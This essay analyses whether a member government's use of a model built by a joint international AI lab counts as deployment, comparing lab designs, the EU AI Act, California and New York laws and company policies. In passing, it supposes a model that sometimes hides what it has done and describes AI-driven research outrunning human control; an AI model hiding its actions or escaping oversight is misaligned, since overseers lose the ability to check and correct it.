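# Member governments' access to models built by a joint international AI lab

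## What is a joint AI lab, and why does it matter what counts as deployment?

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states own and govern together and that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, on those states' behalf. No such lab exists yet, though researchers have published several designs. Some designs require a supermajority of the member states, often two thirds of the votes, to agree before the lab deploys a model, which roughly means putting it to use beyond development and testing. The member states' intelligence services, armies, cyber defence centres and health services may want to use the models too. Whether they have to wait for the vote depends on whether their use counts as deployment.

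Suppose a joint lab has just finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its staff have tested the model for a few weeks, but the members have not voted to deploy it, and their board next meets in two months. Then one member's cyber agency asks to use the model from next week. The agency suspects that intruders have got into the systems that run the national power grid, and it wants to find the weak points before the intruders do. About forty analysts would use the model over a secure line, and the agency has no plan to sell it or release it to the public. The lab's director has to work out whether this use needs a two-thirds vote, the director's own signature, or no permission.

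A strict definition of deployment leaves the grid exposed while governments confer. Under a loose one, a member can go from forty analysts using the model to four thousand without a vote, and the other members may learn only afterwards that it had months of private use of a capability they all paid for.

Parts of this case already exist at private companies. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how authorities can interrupt AI systems that are already running, describes a class of Anthropic models whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made them valuable to cyber-defenders and dangerous in the wrong hands. It also cites reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI were giving the US government early access to models for review in May 2026, and that OpenAI staggered a release the following month after a request from the Trump administration. So some models already go through a period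 when they are finished and a government has seen them, but the public has not. At a joint lab, several governments would have access during that period, each with its own agencies.

### The basic terms

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the lab, train it further for a new purpose, and keep using it after the lab withdraws permission. The lab has no reliable way to recall a copy.

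Under *hosted access*, the model stays on the lab's computers. The user sends it requests and receives answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The lab can log the requests and answers, limit their volume, or cut off access. The drawback for a cyber agency is that the lab may see what the agency is asking about.

*Evaluation access* is access for the purpose of learning what a model can do and how safe it is. The early government reviews just described involve this kind of access. The London policy institute Chatham House suggests that a "CERN for AI", a joint institution named after the European particle physics laboratory, could broker such access for researchers, who would compare the safety, biases and robustness of different models.

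*Operational use* means using a model to do an agency's own work. The forty analysts want to protect a power grid, and anything they learn about the model is a by-product.

An agency with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own machines, while an agency with hosted access depends on a connection that the lab can end at any moment. Either kind of access can be used for evaluation or for operational use, meaning the agency's daily work. A separate category is *internal use*, in which the lab's own staff and systems use the model, for instance to write code for the next model.

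### What exists and what people have proposed

The closest thing to a joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026 to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years to what Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes as a non-profit laboratory. EFAI aims to build frontier models, but it is a public-private venture rather than a lab that states own and govern, and it has not begun work.

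Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Such a body would examine models built by others, whereas a joint lab would have its own models, and the member governments overseeing the lab would also use them.

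Proposals for a joint AI lab differ widely. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two rivals back one lab together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes one exclusive facility, with a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists questions on which plans for a "CERN for AI" differ, including how far the project would centralize development and deployment and how far it would work alongside existing companies. The answers affect where the cyber agency would send its request, because if the lab only trains models and another organization runs them, the agency would have to ask that organization.

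Three designs go into enough detail to test against the opening case.

The philosopher William MacAskill sketches an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He appends a plain-English draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would contract one or more companies to build the AGI. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects most of its specifics to be wrong.

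*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a mainly European institution. Its founders would include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and its budget would be €30–35 billion for the first three years.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries that have talent, data and computing capacity but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose 29 signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

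### Who would decide on deployment

MacAskill gives the fullest voting rule. Countries vote in proportion to their equity in the project. A simple majority settles most matters, but a list of major decisions needs two thirds of the votes. In the body of the note, though not in the draft treaty, these decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The list includes "when to deploy a model" and, as a separate item, when to release a model's weights, which suggests that MacAskill understands deployment as something short of handing out copies. The draft treaty opens by defining "safe", "secure", "beneficial" and "AGI", but it does not define "deploy". The omission matters because the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could decide alone anything that is not on the list.

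Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Member Representative Board, with one political representative per country, to approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions". Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes weighted partly by investment. Proposals would come from a Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts, who would also advise, help write the lab's safety rules and audit how the lab applies them. An Executive Director and four other directors would run the institution day to day without interference from the political board. Whether the cyber agency's request needs the political board's approval depends on the words "significant" and "dissemination". If giving forty analysts access is not a "significant" decision, the directors can approve it themselves. And if "dissemination" means sending a model outside the institution, one could argue that a member state's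 agency working over the lab's own connection is not outside. The blueprint's wording gives little help, since it elsewhere calls the expert board the "Scaling and Dissemination" board.

Abecassis and colleagues set no voting rule. They want quick decisions, with oversight by the member states and freedom for the appointed leadership to act. Two endnotes deal with deployment. In one, they leave deployment strategies to the members, who may choose by use case, sovereignty and cost. In the other, they let the founders decide whether the partnership licenses its models, releases them openly, or has a central body deploy them "with member access". Read literally, that phrase makes members' access part of deployment, but it is a passing remark, and the memo assumes licensing for illustration.

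### What the members would receive

If deployment is hard to define in these designs, the promised benefits might at least show what governments are expected to do with the models.

MacAskill lists three benefits for members beyond what cooperative non-members would receive: a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. Cooperative non-members could buy API access to models that the organisation chooses to open up. None of these benefits gives government agencies early use of models. Yet the draft treaty also promises non-members that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, which makes sense only if some governments will have the models in their security services. MacAskill would also encrypt the weights, split them among the founders and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone reassembles them. That would stop an agency from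 taking a copy, but it would do less to prevent hosted access, because the lab has to run a model to test it and could also run it for an agency's analysts.

Petropoulos and colleagues describe three stages of release, based on how dangerous the model is. The lab would publish its early models openly. It would license the weights of models too risky to publish to qualified firms in return for funding. For models that raise extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and sell answers through its own product team. The scheme is meant for firms and their customers, and a cyber agency does not obviously belong at any of the stages. A separate chapter on membership would give full members "access to upper-tier security models" and partial members access only to less sensitive work. None of the three designs comes closer to giving governments a right to use the models. But the proposal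 does not specify which public bodies could exercise that right, for what purposes, or whether they must wait until the member board has approved a release. This gap matters most for the kind of model in the opening case. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep AI cybersecurity work in-house because a defensive advance could also help attackers.

In the Oxford Martin memo, by contrast, government use is close to the main purpose of the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries relying on American or Chinese models risk having their supplier degrade the service or cut it off, while countries that abstain from using them fall behind. They object to Meta's Llama models partly because the licence forbids most military applications, and they hold that defence planning should not rely on systems to which a state can lose legal access. Their proposed partnership would bring guaranteed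 access, stronger military capabilities and better public services. They do not address the conflict between guaranteed access and a vote on deployment. Either the other members can withhold a finished model from the cyber agency, in which case its government depends on its allies instead of a foreign company, or they cannot, and the vote does not apply to members' own use.

None of the three designs settles whether a member agency's use is deployment. MacAskill includes the vote but doesn't define deployment. Petropoulos and colleagues provide for access without saying who may use it or when, and the Oxford Martin memo leaves the question to the founders.

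The Center for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has approached the problem through containment. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as precedents for how a joint lab could operate and make decisions. Another CIGI proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, contains a similar rule: states would permit very high-risk AI only if a joint lab both develops and runs it. The rule would keep the weights away from the cyber agency, but it would not clearly rule out a hosted connection, since the model would still run inside the lab while the agency worked outside. Pathogens have no equivalent, because nobody can use one remotely.

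### Why stopping might need fewer votes than starting

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) sorts voting rules by whether votes are weighted, whether a decision takes a majority, a supermajority or unanimity, and whether some decisions need a special majority. A joint AI lab could require fewer votes to halt a model's deployment than to approve it, for example one third instead of two thirds.

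The reason is that deploying a dangerous model is harder to undo than halting a safe one. If members halt a safe model, they lose some weeks of use and can then vote to resume. But a dangerous model may do its harm before they next meet, and they can't reverse the release by a later vote if the weights have left the lab.

The one-third threshold for halting a model also fits the two-thirds threshold for deploying it. Any group with more than a third of the votes can block a deployment, and the one-third rule lets the same group halt it after the vote. Suppose members with 40 per cent of the votes agree to a deployment and then see alarming test results. If a halt took a simple majority, they could not stop a model that they could have blocked a month earlier.

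The principle concerns whether a step can be reversed more than whether it stops work. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) sets out rules for research projects that illustrate this. More than 33 per cent of the governing body can pause a project, and a single person can do so where safety is critical. Stopping a project takes more than half, and winding it down takes more than 66 per cent. All three steps halt work, temporarily or permanently, but the threshold rises as the step becomes harder to undo.

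One objection to a low halting threshold is that a minority could threaten a halt to win something unrelated. MacAskill lists bureaucracy, and the resulting risk of falling behind competitors, among the drawbacks of an international project, and frequent halts would make both worse. A hospital or grid operator that loses the model for a month may also suffer damage that a later vote to resume cannot repair. The case for a low threshold is therefore strongest when a model is new, and it weakens as more agencies come to depend on the model.

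MacAskill does not list a halt among the major decisions. Unless the organisation added it, a halt would need only an ordinary majority, which the United States would hold alone. The other founders would have kill switches. MacAskill wants one in every data centre, within reach of every founder's leaders, to guard against an American seizure of the project. He does not say whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, any founder could in practice force a halt.

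Whatever the voting thresholds are, they apply only to what the charter counts as deployment. Suppose the lab in the opening case needs two-thirds of its members to approve a deployment and one-third to halt it, and its charter defines deployment as release to the public or to paying customers. The cyber agency then needs no vote to get access, and the director lets it in. Three weeks later, a test shows that the model sometimes hides what it has done, and a third of the members vote to halt deployment. The agency can legally keep using the model, because its access never counted as deployment and so isn't covered by the vote to halt.

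One way around the problem is to require the members' votes before the computers can run a job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) speculatively proposes, for extreme circumstances only, that several parties share a "start switch", so that chips would run a job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. The proposal covers running a finished model (inference) as well as training one. The switch would therefore apply to the agency's forty analysts whether or not their work counted as deployment. But the parties would need to know enough about the job to judge it, and a cyber agency may be unwilling to tell its allies where its country's power grid is weak.

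The alternative is a wider definition that counts any use outside the lab as deployment. The cyber agency would then have to wait, and so would a government safety institute that wants to test the model, even though the members need its findings before they can vote sensibly. A charter could make an exception for evaluation, but someone would have to police it. An analyst who tests how well the model finds flaws in a live power grid is both evaluating the model and defending the grid.

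## How do current laws and company rules define deployment?

Legislators wrote today's AI laws for companies, and none of these laws expressly covers a government that uses a model from a developer it partly owns. A joint lab in Europe or California might still have to obey them, and whoever drafts its charter will probably borrow their wording. But a charter might require a two-thirds vote before deployment, while the laws mostly require a developer to assess risks, publish a report or notify a regulator.

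### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define "deployment". It uses four narrower terms, and the marked-up text of *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, did not change them. The amendment was the first formal change to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its main effect is to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

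In EU law, *placing on the market* means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. *Making available* means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use in line with its intended purpose, either to a deployer or "for own use" in the EU. A *deployer* is any person or body, including a public authority or agency, that uses a system under its own authority. If a member's health service used a system built by the joint lab, the health service would be the deployer and the lab would be the provider.

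The lab might reply that it is not commercial, since its members fund it and receive its models free. Free supply counts under the Act, so the argument depends on the meaning of "commercial". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) interprets the word using the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit body can also act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. A single loan of a model to one cyber agency would look less commercial than a standing service for nine governments.

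Even if the lab won this argument, it would gain little, because "putting into service" has no commercial condition. The term covers both supply to someone else and the provider's own use. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to a developer's own use, because this isn't explicit in the Act, but finds the case that it does reasonable. If it does apply, it makes no difference whether the cyber agency counts as the lab's customer or, through its government's share, as part of the lab.

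The EU AI Act also separates models from systems. A general-purpose model is the trained network, while a system is what people use, such as a chatbot built around the model. A system comes under the Act when its provider puts it into service. For general-purpose models, the Act's article on scope mentions only placing on the market, so the lab could argue that it had put a model to work without placing it on the market. Recital 97 closes most of this gap by counting a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The forty analysts would need such a system, with logins, a screen to type into and tools for reading code.

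The same recital exempts a developer's "purely internal processes" if they are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which a frontier model would easily exceed.

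The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include examples that help identify the provider when several governments own a lab and companies build its models. If one body has a model built on its behalf and places it on the market, that body is the provider, which suggests that the provider would be the joint lab rather than its contractors. Under the guidelines, a consortium's provider is usually its coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The examples of placing a model on the market include providing access through an API and copying the model onto a customer's own computers, so both hosted access and a transfer of weights count.

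All these terms concern the EU. A Canadian agency that used the lab's model in Ottawa would probably fall outside the Act unless someone used the output in the EU. Whether a request brings the lab under EU law could therefore depend on which member makes it.

### The exclusion for military and national security purposes

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems on the market, in service or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also does not affect EU countries' powers over national security. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change either provision.

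The exclusion depends on what a system is used for and applies "regardless of the type of entity". The Act does not cover a private contractor that uses a system only for defence work, but it does cover an army hospital that uses one to schedule civilian patients. A member's intelligence service could therefore use a joint-lab system without the Act applying, but its health service could not.

An agency can also gain or lose the exclusion depending on how it uses an AI system. Under recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a system built for security purposes falls within the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian purposes, law enforcement or public security. The recital also leaves security bodies free to use AI systems for the excluded purposes.

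National security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, according to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law. In the power grid case, searching the grid's control systems for a foreign intelligence service is national security work under most interpretations. But if the analysts pass their findings to the police, or help the grid company with routine software repairs, the purpose is no longer exclusively national security. The forty analysts might move in and out of exclusively national security work several times in one week while their access to the model stays the same.

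Under EU law, a system can be put into service for military purposes, but it is then exempt from the rules. The charter of a joint lab could use the same structure, counting an agency's use of a model as deployment but exempting some of that use from the vote. A vote to halt deployment could then still cover the agency's use.

The EU AI Act would not exempt a lab created by treaty simply because it is an international organisation. The Act exempts such organisations only when they use AI systems under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, and only if they protect fundamental rights adequately.

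### Research and testing before release

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, so a government safety institute could examine the joint lab's new model in a closed test environment without falling under it. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act treats separately. Temporary tests outside a laboratory do not count as putting a system into service if they meet the Act's conditions and aim to gather data and check whether the system conforms to the rules. An agency that ran the model on a live power grid to remove intruders would struggle to describe its work as such a test.

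A second exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A joint lab modelled on CERN might try to rely on it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that the exclusion is narrow and does not cover research aimed at a product. It would cover, for example, a model trained only so that researchers can study its inner workings. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might read the exclusion more broadly, to include AI research on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Even then, if one member's cyber agency used the model to defend a grid, science would no longer be the model's sole purpose, and the whole lab could lose the exclusion.

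### California's third-party test

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a much simpler rule. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a "third party" use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software, unless the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception covers access for a government tester but not for the forty analysts, who mainly want to find intruders.

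The statute does not define "third party", but on an ordinary reading a member state is a third party to its own lab. The lab and the state are separate legal bodies, and the state's cyber agency has its own staff, budget and chain of command. A share in the lab gives the state a vote but does not make the state's employees employees of the lab.

The opposite reading would treat an owner as part of the developer's group. SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. But the statute uses this definition to add up the revenue of large developers, and it never excludes affiliates from being third parties. If a court adopted this reading anyway, members of a joint lab could face different rules for the same use. In MacAskill's design, the United States might count as controlling the lab because it holds a majority of the votes,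 while the Netherlands clearly would not. American agencies' use of the model would then be internal, but a Dutch agency doing the same work would trigger the rules on deployment. A charter that borrowed California's wording would have to specify whether members are third parties.

The consequences under SB 53 are modest whether the agency's use counts as deployment or as internal use. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and may redact passages to protect US national security. If the agency's use counted as internal instead, a large developer would have to review the risks before using the model "extensively internally" and send summaries of its internal-use assessments to California's Office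 of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. A lab funded by government contributions may have no revenue in that sense, so the large-developer duties might not apply to the agency's use in either case.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Giving a US federal agency the model would still be deployment, but the developer would not have to count risks from the agency's lawful work. The exclusion does not cover a British or Japanese agency using the same model for the same purpose.

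### New York and a federal bill

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. The earlier text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. Under the first half of that definition, the agency's use would have counted as deployment whether or not a member is a third party.

The legislature dropped those words. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition and its exception for development and evaluation. Separate duties, much like California's, cover internal use.

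Under New York's act, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the act's list of persons runs from individuals and joint ventures to "any other nongovernmental organization". An intergovernmental lab could argue that it is not a person and that none of the act applies to it. That argument would be harder for a company in which governments only hold shares. The legislature has also exempted one research consortium, Empire AI, by name, which suggests that publicly backed projects can get special treatment.

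An agency that received the weights would probably have no duties either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Under the law, whoever trained the model remains responsible, even when someone else holds a working copy.

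According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Giving a member government the model's weights would plainly qualify. Hosted access keeps the model in the lab's custody, but the definition also seems to cover it, because the agency's analysts would be using the model from outside the lab. A member that wanted to avoid the rule could still argue that the model never left the lab's custody.

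The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and would bar those that did not comply from deploying their models. Kwon and Casper find that the ban would not affect a model that its developer never releases. Officials also cannot ask for material about a model they do not know exists. Members of a joint lab would be better placed than a regulator because they would know that the lab had trained the model, though they might not know which agencies were using it.

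### Company rules and the EU code of practice

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR observed that many developers' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release. A joint lab with such a policy could let government agencies use a model for months before the final safety tests were due. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

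Some companies have since added rules that depend on what a model can do. Pistillo quotes thresholds from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for models that could speed up AI research. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. These thresholds can apply before release, but they are based on AI research skills, so a cyber agency's work would not trigger them.

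Companies and researchers that define internal deployment usually do so by who has access to the model. Meta's 2026 framework, as quoted by Pistillo, limits it to models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". Under that definition, giving the forty analysts access would not count as internal deployment unless the lab hired them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy uses a looser definition, which allows the company to give a few outside experts access. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* divides deployment into internal use by the developer and external release to the public or to private customers. A government that part-owns the developer does not fit easily into either category, because it is neither the developer nor a private customer.

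The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering member agencies. Its glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which is broad enough to include lab staff, a safety institute and a spy agency. Signatories also agree to go ahead with developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If a joint lab signed, it would have to judge those risks before the cyber agency started using the model, at least if the AI Act covers that model.

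The code has weak points when nobody outside the developer can see the model at work. Signatories must send the EU a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For models used only internally, Kwon and Casper point out, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. Signatories must update a report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains access to new tools, but they decide for themselves what is material. Connecting the lab's model to software that scans a live power grid looks like such a change, but if the agency made the connection on its own machines, the lab might learn of it late or never.

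### Why internal use may carry risks of its own

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, made the fullest early case for regulating internal use. It argued that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, so both the benefits and the dangers will arise before the public sees anything. Apollo Research called the governance of such use a blind spot because most attention had gone to how AI systems interact with the public.

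The most serious worry is about AI research. A company can use its best model to design and train the next one, and then use that model to work on its successor. If models do more and more of this work, progress could speed up until people can no longer understand, check or control the results. None of this requires a public release, so a safety test just before release would come too late.

Kwon and Casper add more ordinary reasons for concern. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request because the company has not trained them to refuse. Staff may also be able to change the model's standing instructions or let it run code on company servers. The tasks tend to involve sensitive data and important systems. If something goes wrong, no customers, journalists or outside researchers are in a position to notice.

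These arguments show that harm could go unseen, but they offer less evidence of how often it happens, which the same secrecy makes hard to measure. Their starting point has become easier to support since April 2025. Anthropic has described its staff using late versions of Claude Opus 4.6 increasingly widely while it was still in training, according to Pistillo, and its chief executive has said that AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's internal code, as Kwon and Casper report. California and New York have also written internal use into law. Neither state has defined "extensive" use, and the Opus 4.6 example suggests why that is difficult, since use can spread from team to team without any single day on which deployment began.

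The worry about AI research mostly does not apply to a member agency unless it has its own research programme, but the other concerns do. A cyber agency would want a version of the model that does not refuse to write attack code, and would connect it to some of the country's most sensitive systems, and the public would not see any of this. The lab can discipline its own employees and read their logs, but it has no authority over a member government's analysts and may not be allowed to know what they are doing. The agency answers to its own government's overseers, but they have no duty to protect the other members.

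Rules written for internal use assume that one organisation both builds the model and controls everyone who uses it, so they are a poor substitute for rules on use by government agencies, even where the risks look alike.

The table shows how the definitions apply to four kinds of users of a newly finished model, assuming that the government tester only evaluates the model and the member agency uses it for its own work.

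| Definition | Lab staff | Government tester | Member agency | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably covered once the model runs inside a working system; narrow exception for pure science | Not covered before release; live tests must meet special conditions | Covered for civilian work in the EU; excluded if solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Not deployment; internal-use duties for large developers | Not deployment | Deployment if the member is a third party, which is the more natural reading | Deployment |
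| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, if the lab is a "person" | Not deployment | As in California, if the lab is a "person" | Deployment, if the lab is a "person" |
| New York's earlier text | Deployment under the words "to use" | Depends on the exceptions for testing | Deployment under the words "to use" | Deployment |
| Federal bill of September 2025 | Not deployment | Deployment on the wording, if the tester has outside access | Deployment if weights leave the lab; probably also with hosted access | Deployment |
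| EU code of practice | Use | Use | Use, if the AI Act covers the model | Use |
| Meta's definition of internal deployment | Internal | Not internal | Not internal, unless the analysts join the staff | Not internal |

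## Is a model deployed when a member's agency uses it?

Most of the legal definitions would count the cyber agency's work on the power grid as deployment, or come close to doing so, but the founders of a joint lab can write their own definition. The better choice is to count a member agency's operational use as deployment and to exclude evaluation that stays in a closed setting. There are serious arguments for exempting members altogether, but most of them support making the decision quickly rather than skipping it.

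### The case that it is not deployment

The members own the lab, pay for its computers and sit on its board, so their agencies look more like departments of the developer than like customers. A company whose accounts department tries out an unreleased model is using it internally, and a government could claim the same treatment for its ministries. Even with private firms, the distinction between developer and agency is already less clear. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has placed a handful of engineers inside the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks, to help it use and customise Mythos, Anthropic's family of models with unusual hacking skills. If a lab's own staff work alongside an agency's analysts, it is hard to say that the model has been deployed outside the lab.

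But the draft treaty in Forethought's note gives the intellectual property in everything the lab makes to the lab itself, not to the members that own it. Eight of the nine founders share 15 per cent of the equity, or just under 2 per cent each if they split it evenly, and holding shares in the lab does not entitle a member to take the model. The lab also has no authority over a member's analysts. Embedded engineers would make up for this only if they saw the operations themselves, and the Financial Times's sources did not know whether Anthropic's engineers were assisting with any operations.

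The users are also few, and their governments have vetted them. When Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release, it gave the model to about 40 organisations, including the NSA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On this view, limiting access to a few trustworthy users is itself the safety measure, so a charter should not treat use by a small group of analysts with security clearances like release to the public.

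A clearance shows that a person is loyal to their own state, but not what that state will do with the model. The number of analysts doesn't limit the amount of work either, since one analyst can set many copies of a model to work at once. And giving a model to only a few users still counts as releasing it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a few trusted partners, its chief executive said the model was "launching" in limited preview. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), similarly provides for government access to a model before its developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government a trusted partner too, and the provision is in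 a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

Supporters of an exemption can also argue that hosted access is easy to reverse, whereas the two-thirds vote exists mainly because a public release is hard to reverse. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A joint lab could likewise disconnect an agency within minutes, but it could not take back what the agency had already obtained, such as a list of flaws the model had found in a foreign telephone network.

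The most practical argument is that governments would join a lab partly for its security uses, and few would pay billions to get its models no sooner than the public. President Trump told national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A government used to getting models that quickly would be unhappy to wait two months for a board meeting.

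In the same article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objects to any limits set by a supplier. He argued that an AI company should not tell the military how to use a model, just as Raytheon does not tell it how to use its missiles. This argument is weaker against a joint lab than against Anthropic, because the lab's limits would come from other governments under a treaty the member had signed.

Each member also contributes on the understanding that it will get a vote before any other member uses a dangerous model. If waiting for a vote takes too long, the founders can let the board vote within days, or approve some defensive uses in advance. Either would help the cyber agency protect its grid while leaving the decision with the members.

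### The case that it is deployment

The harm a model can do depends more on its capabilities and who acts on its answers than on how many people use it. Ten people asking for a way into a water company's control systems pose more danger than a million asking for recipes. Semafor notes that Anthropic had offered Mythos to selected institutions to help them build defences. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first used the model on its own systems, then tested vulnerabilities on Microsoft systems, and has now begun to explore offensive operations. Each of the NSA's steps raised the possible harm without requiring more users.

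Governments can answer that their agencies already work under the law. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that people would always check the models' output for compliance, Defense One reports. But such checks enforce the agency's own national law, which may give other members little protection. Ministries in several member states probably run the same Microsoft software, so all of them have an interest in whether the NSA reports a flaw in it to get it fixed or keeps the flaw to use later.

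State agencies can also use police, soldiers and courts to act on a model's bad advice, whereas a company that follows such advice loses money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Pentagon, before removing Anthropic's tools, used them in Maven, a military system that helps analyse intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran.

Most government work is more routine than this. Ministries write letters, plan timetables and check forms, and a board that voted on every such use would have little time for anything else. This is a good reason to treat minor uses differently from serious ones, but it doesn't justify exempting owners, because their uses include the most serious ones.

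Exempting member governments' use from the vote could also leave the vote covering very little, because those governments may be a model's main users while it is too dangerous for the public. The exemption could also extend to private organizations. Under Executive Order 14409, US officials are to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. If a joint lab's members could pass on their access in the same way, a private bank could end up with an unapproved model as part of its government's "internal" use.

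The founders could prevent this by limiting the exemption to named agencies, a fixed number of users and purely defensive work. That would be a sensible rule, but it would exempt uses based on their purpose and likely effect rather than on ownership. Purpose and likely effect are also better grounds than ownership for defining deployment.

### Four tests

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break access into three elements: which parts of a model a user gets, what the user may do with them, and which group the user belongs to. For a vote on deployment, members also need to know why the agency wants the model and what will happen to the results. Four tests cover these points:

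- *Recipient*: does anyone outside the lab use the model? If so, this points towards deployment.
- *Purpose*: does the user want to learn about the model or to get work done? Getting work done points towards deployment.
- *Effect*: does anyone outside the lab act on the model's output? If so, this points towards deployment.
- *Control*: can the lab still end the use? If it cannot, this points towards deployment.

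The effect test should count only the model's output, not findings about the model. If a safety institute reports that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that is a finding, and governments should act on it. A password the model stole while breaking in is output. If findings counted too, every useful evaluation would become a deployment once somebody acted on what it found.

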